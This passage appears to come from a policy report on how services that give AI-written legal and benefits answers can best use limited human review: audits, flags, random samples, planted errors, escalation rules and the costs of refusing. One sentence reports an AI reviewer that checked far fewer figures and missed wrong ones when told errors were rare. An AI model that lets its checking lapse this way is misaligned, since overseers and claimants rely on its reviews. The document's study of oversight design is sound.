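A more informative test took place in spring 2026 on another court chatbot, which helps people in Nevada with family law and probate. Nevada's court administrators let law professor Keith Porcaro's class at Duke University examine what the chatbot had told real users. The students' *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) avoids several weaknesses of the other tests. Outsiders rated the answers, and the questions came from people with legal problems, who may tell a confused story or leave out an important fact.

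Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that the class rated the answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. The top rating went to correct answers that gave the user a next step, and the lowest to wrong or misleading answers that could harm someone who followed them. About 46% of sessions received the top rating, and about 1%, or roughly 15 sessions, received the lowest.

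Unlike GOV.UK Chat's 90% score, the scale separates harmful answers from merely unhelpful ones. However, the raters saw only what users had typed. If someone never mentioned that a deadline had passed, a wrong answer could look correct, so the true share of harmful answers may be higher.

The audit recommended that the chatbot get better at recognising dangerous situations and suggest calling the emergency services or child protection. Alaska's longer list of test questions covered this with a question from someone whose husband hits them, but the shortened list of 16 does not.

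Porcaro is unsure whether 1% is acceptable, and argues that courts should compare a chatbot with the other help they could offer. A court could give its helpline staff a sample of the questions the chatbot answered, then have the same reviewers rate both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

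## How should limited human review be used?

Few services can pay someone to check every answer, so most have to choose which to check. It is usually best for reviewers to spend most of their time on the answers most likely to be wrong, checking them before users see them, and a small part on a random sample. Any method of picking out risky answers will miss some kinds of error, which reviewers can find in the random sample.

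### Four ways to choose

| Policy | Errors it can catch | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Review every output** | Any that a reviewer can recognise | Before the user sees the answer |
| **Review flagged outputs** | Those that match a known risk or that the system is unsure about | Before, if the service holds the answer back |
| **Audit a random sample** | Any kind, but only within the sample | Usually after, so it mainly protects later users |
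| **Review on complaint or appeal** | Those that someone notices and reports | After |

Citizens Advice reviewed every draft in its trial of Caddy. A flag for human review can come from a simple rule (such as checking all answers about eligibility), a model trained on past errors, or a measure of the AI's confidence.

Random audits can be thorough because they cover few cases. Each month, American states draw a random sample of households receiving food aid through SNAP. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). They can therefore find undeclared income that someone reading only the file would miss.

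### 10,000 answers and 2,000 checks

Suppose a benefits service produces 10,000 answers a month, and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. Its reviewers can check 2,000 answers a month. They catch 60% of the wrong answers they read and correct every one they catch. One wrong answer in ten leads to a complaint. These figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Wrong answers reviewed | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
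| **Review all 10,000, with five times the staff** | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| **Review 2,000 at random** | 100 | 60 | 440 |
| **Review 2,000 flagged answers that include 80% of the errors** | 400 | 240 | 260 |
| **The same, but the flag misses confident errors** | 200 | 120 | 380 |
| **Review complaints only** | 50 | 30, after the harm | 470 |

With a good flag, the same staff catch four times as many errors as they would by checking at random. They leave only 60 more errors uncaught than a staff large enough to check everything would.

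The fourth row assumes that the AI is confident about half of its wrong answers. The flag finds 80% of the other 250 errors but none of the confident ones. For example, an AI may be confident that someone with £18,000 in savings does not qualify if the person never mentions that part of the money is exempt compensation.

If the AI were confident about 400 of its 500 errors, the flag would pick out only 80 errors and reviewers would catch 48, fewer than if they checked answers at random. A flag is worth using only if it selects a larger share of the errors than of all answers, which here means more than 20% of the errors.

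The service could instead check all 10,000 answers, spending a fifth of the usual time on each. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute turns up fewer errors than the one before. On that model, the hurried checks would catch about 17% of the errors, or 84, more than careful random review catches. But the model assumes that reviewers can start finding errors immediately, whereas someone checking a legal answer must first read the question and find the rule.

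A service that reviews only flagged answers cannot tell whether the third or fourth row describes it. It could find out by moving 200 of its checks to a random sample of the 8,000 unflagged answers. The sample would contain two or three wrong answers if the flag worked well, and seven or eight if it missed confident errors. A few months of samples would show which was true, provided that specialists researched each answer from scratch. During that time, the service would miss up to 24 more errors a month.

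Stopping checks on a topic requires more evidence. By Lijo's formula, a service needs to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers on that topic are wrong.

Chohlas-Wood compared two types of flag in a simulation based on real SNAP records, where the errors were in officials' decisions. One was a risk score, which ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error but does not show where the error is. The other was a hypothetical AI system that identifies a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. The simulation included 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) with payment error rates of at least 6%, the level at which states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

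AI flags alone brought 19 of the 27 states below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. Much of that difference follows from the assumptions that checking an AI flag took five minutes and corrected 80% of real errors, while searching one part of a file without a flag took ten minutes and corrected 50%. When Chohlas-Wood changed which errors the AI could detect, the number of states that AI flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to all 27.

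### Why people miss rare errors

The example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, however rare those errors are. Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers would catch a smaller share when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first of these experiments, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

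*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they needed more evidence before reporting one when targets were rare. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect is probably smaller than the published one. The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which office reviewers seldom do.

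Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

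Wandering attention may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame it for most misses in their experiment with 60 people. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it may also check less when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo told one that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were. Compared with when it was given the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none.

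A better AI may also leave errors that are harder to recognise. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial facial recognition systems had wrongly matched. The volunteers were worse at spotting the false matches that occurred even under stricter security settings. This was not because those errors were rarer, since everyone saw the same number of pairs from each setting.

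None of these people were reviewing legal or benefits answers, so the size of the effect in that work is unknown. If it exists, it is another reason to use flags, because 20% of the flagged answers in the example are wrong, compared with 5% of a random sample. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors in the random sample, reviewing that sample would leave 460 wrong answers instead of 440.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is unlikely to keep them careful. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time, while one who catches 60% of the errors and makes no other mistakes is right 98% of the time. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the scores would be 99% and 99.6%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the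 AI improves.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how carefully people check by planting errors in the material they review. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication of performance. For decisions that have consequences for a screener, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their formula implies that reaching 0.9 would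 take nearly 400 tests per screener.

A benefits service would need a long time to show each reviewer 100 planted errors. If 3% of the answers were planted errors, each reviewer would have to check more than 3,000 answers to see that many. The service could measure the whole team's performance much sooner. It would also have to stop any planted error that a reviewer approved from reaching a claimant.

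When researchers planted errors in AI-written text, reviewers caught fewer than the 60% in the example. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, whereas AI reviewers were particularly bad at noticing omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers in the example caught only 30% of errors, 380 wrong answers would remain with the good flag, instead of 260.

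Planting errors can also make reviewers more attentive, but mostly to the kind of error planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Students found the frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without planting. For the other letter, the increase from 66.9% to 69.9% was not statistically significant. A service that planted only invented citations might therefore do little to help reviewers notice missing exemptions.

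The students almost never reported a letter that was not there, but on harder tasks, people who miss less may also raise more false alarms. Epping and colleagues tested 290 people on a platform that gave the correct answer after some of the images. When half of those images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. Reviewers who expect more errors may likewise reject more correct answers.

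### When should a system pass a case to a person?

Passing a case to a person is called escalation. The simplest method is to escalate whenever the AI's confidence falls below a set level. A more complete approach, called learning to defer, also takes account of how well the person is likely to do. Developers collect past cases with the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct one, then train a system to predict who will be right. Escalation is worthwhile when:

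(chance the AI is wrong − chance the person is wrong) × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose a wrong answer costs a claimant £400 on average, a review costs £15, and an adviser is wrong on 5% of such questions. If the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, review saves an expected £60 and is worth paying for. If the chance is 6%, review saves an expected £4, which is less than it costs. If the adviser would also get the question wrong, it is not worth sending to that adviser, however unsure the AI is.

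People's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most earlier systems treated it as fixed. Their system uses the reviewer's recent results to account for changes such as fatigue, and it made better decisions about when to defer to the reviewer in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

All of this depends on estimating how likely the AI is to be wrong. Developers can ask the model how confident it is, look at the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Repeating the question will not expose an error that the model makes every time.

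*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence that grows with difficulty is more harmful than uniform overconfidence because it makes the riskiest answers look more like the safe ones. If a model overstated its confidence by the same amount on every question, it would still rank its answers correctly, and a service could compensate by setting a higher confidence threshold.

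Even so, a model's confidence can help decide which answers a person should check. In a small test in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a model got 62 of 100 items right. The researchers ranked its answers by confidence, using signals such as agreement between repeated attempts. Of the 50 most confident answers, 47 were right, so a person who checked only the other 50 would have seen 35 of the 38 errors. Within that less confident half, the ranking did not show which answers were more likely to be right. The model got six of the more confident 25 right and nine of the least confident 25.

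People may not correct doubtful cases even when those cases are identified. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence items. When people saw the AI's suggested answers to these items, they adopted wrong ones more often than not. A service could ask reviewers to answer escalated questions before they see the AI's draft, although this would take longer.

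Helping reviewers find the evidence may work better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking requests for a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers who used the tool, which cited material from the case, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it.

Language models can also decide when to escalate a case to a human reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether models consider the consequences of errors when making this decision, and found that they did so only when they reasoned at length first.

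### What caution costs

In the example, the good flag also selects 1,600 correct answers. If the service holds back everything it flags, then for each error reviewers catch, about seven people wait for an answer that was already correct. If reviewers also reject 10% of correct answers, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, 160 people lose a correct answer.

Waiting for review does the most harm when a deadline is close. If demand rose by a quarter and the system still flagged a fifth of answers, the review backlog would grow by another 500 answers each month. The threshold for escalation should therefore depend on how busy the reviewers are, a problem that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) examines. Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment could delay benefits and lead officials to ask applicants for more documents, especially when flags are wrong.

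A service without enough reviewers could refuse to answer flagged questions. In the example, it would withhold 400 wrong answers and 1,600 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Refusal may be sensible when the person can phone an advice centre the next morning, because losing a right answer then does little harm. But someone with no other adviser may miss out on a benefit or turn to a chatbot with no safeguards. A refusal should therefore come with an appointment or a phone number that somebody answers, and the service should count how many people get help that way.

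A single confidence threshold may lead to more delays and refusals for people who write in languages other than English, and they may already have fewer places to get advice. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which such a threshold let through English requests more often than requests in other languages. A separate threshold for each language could reduce the gap, but a lower threshold might also let through more wrong answers.

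### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints and appeals cost less because staff look only at disputed cases. But a person has to discover the error first, which is less likely when a tool wrongly tells them that they do not qualify for a benefit. They may never apply, and so will have no refusal letter to appeal. Someone wrongly told that they do qualify will probably apply and find out when the office refuses.

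A service that relied on complaints would therefore hear more about people wrongly told they qualify for benefits than about people wrongly told they don't. Adjusting the AI in response might make it more cautious about telling people they qualify, and so increase the errors that people report less often.

Even a random audit can miss these people if it samples the wrong group. The monthly SNAP sample includes only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out anyone who was wrongly turned away or never applied. To find them, a service could have an adviser check a random sample of conversations in which the AI said someone did not qualify. The adviser could also contact users who had agreed to it, ask about facts they had not mentioned, such as where their savings came from, and help those who qualified to apply.
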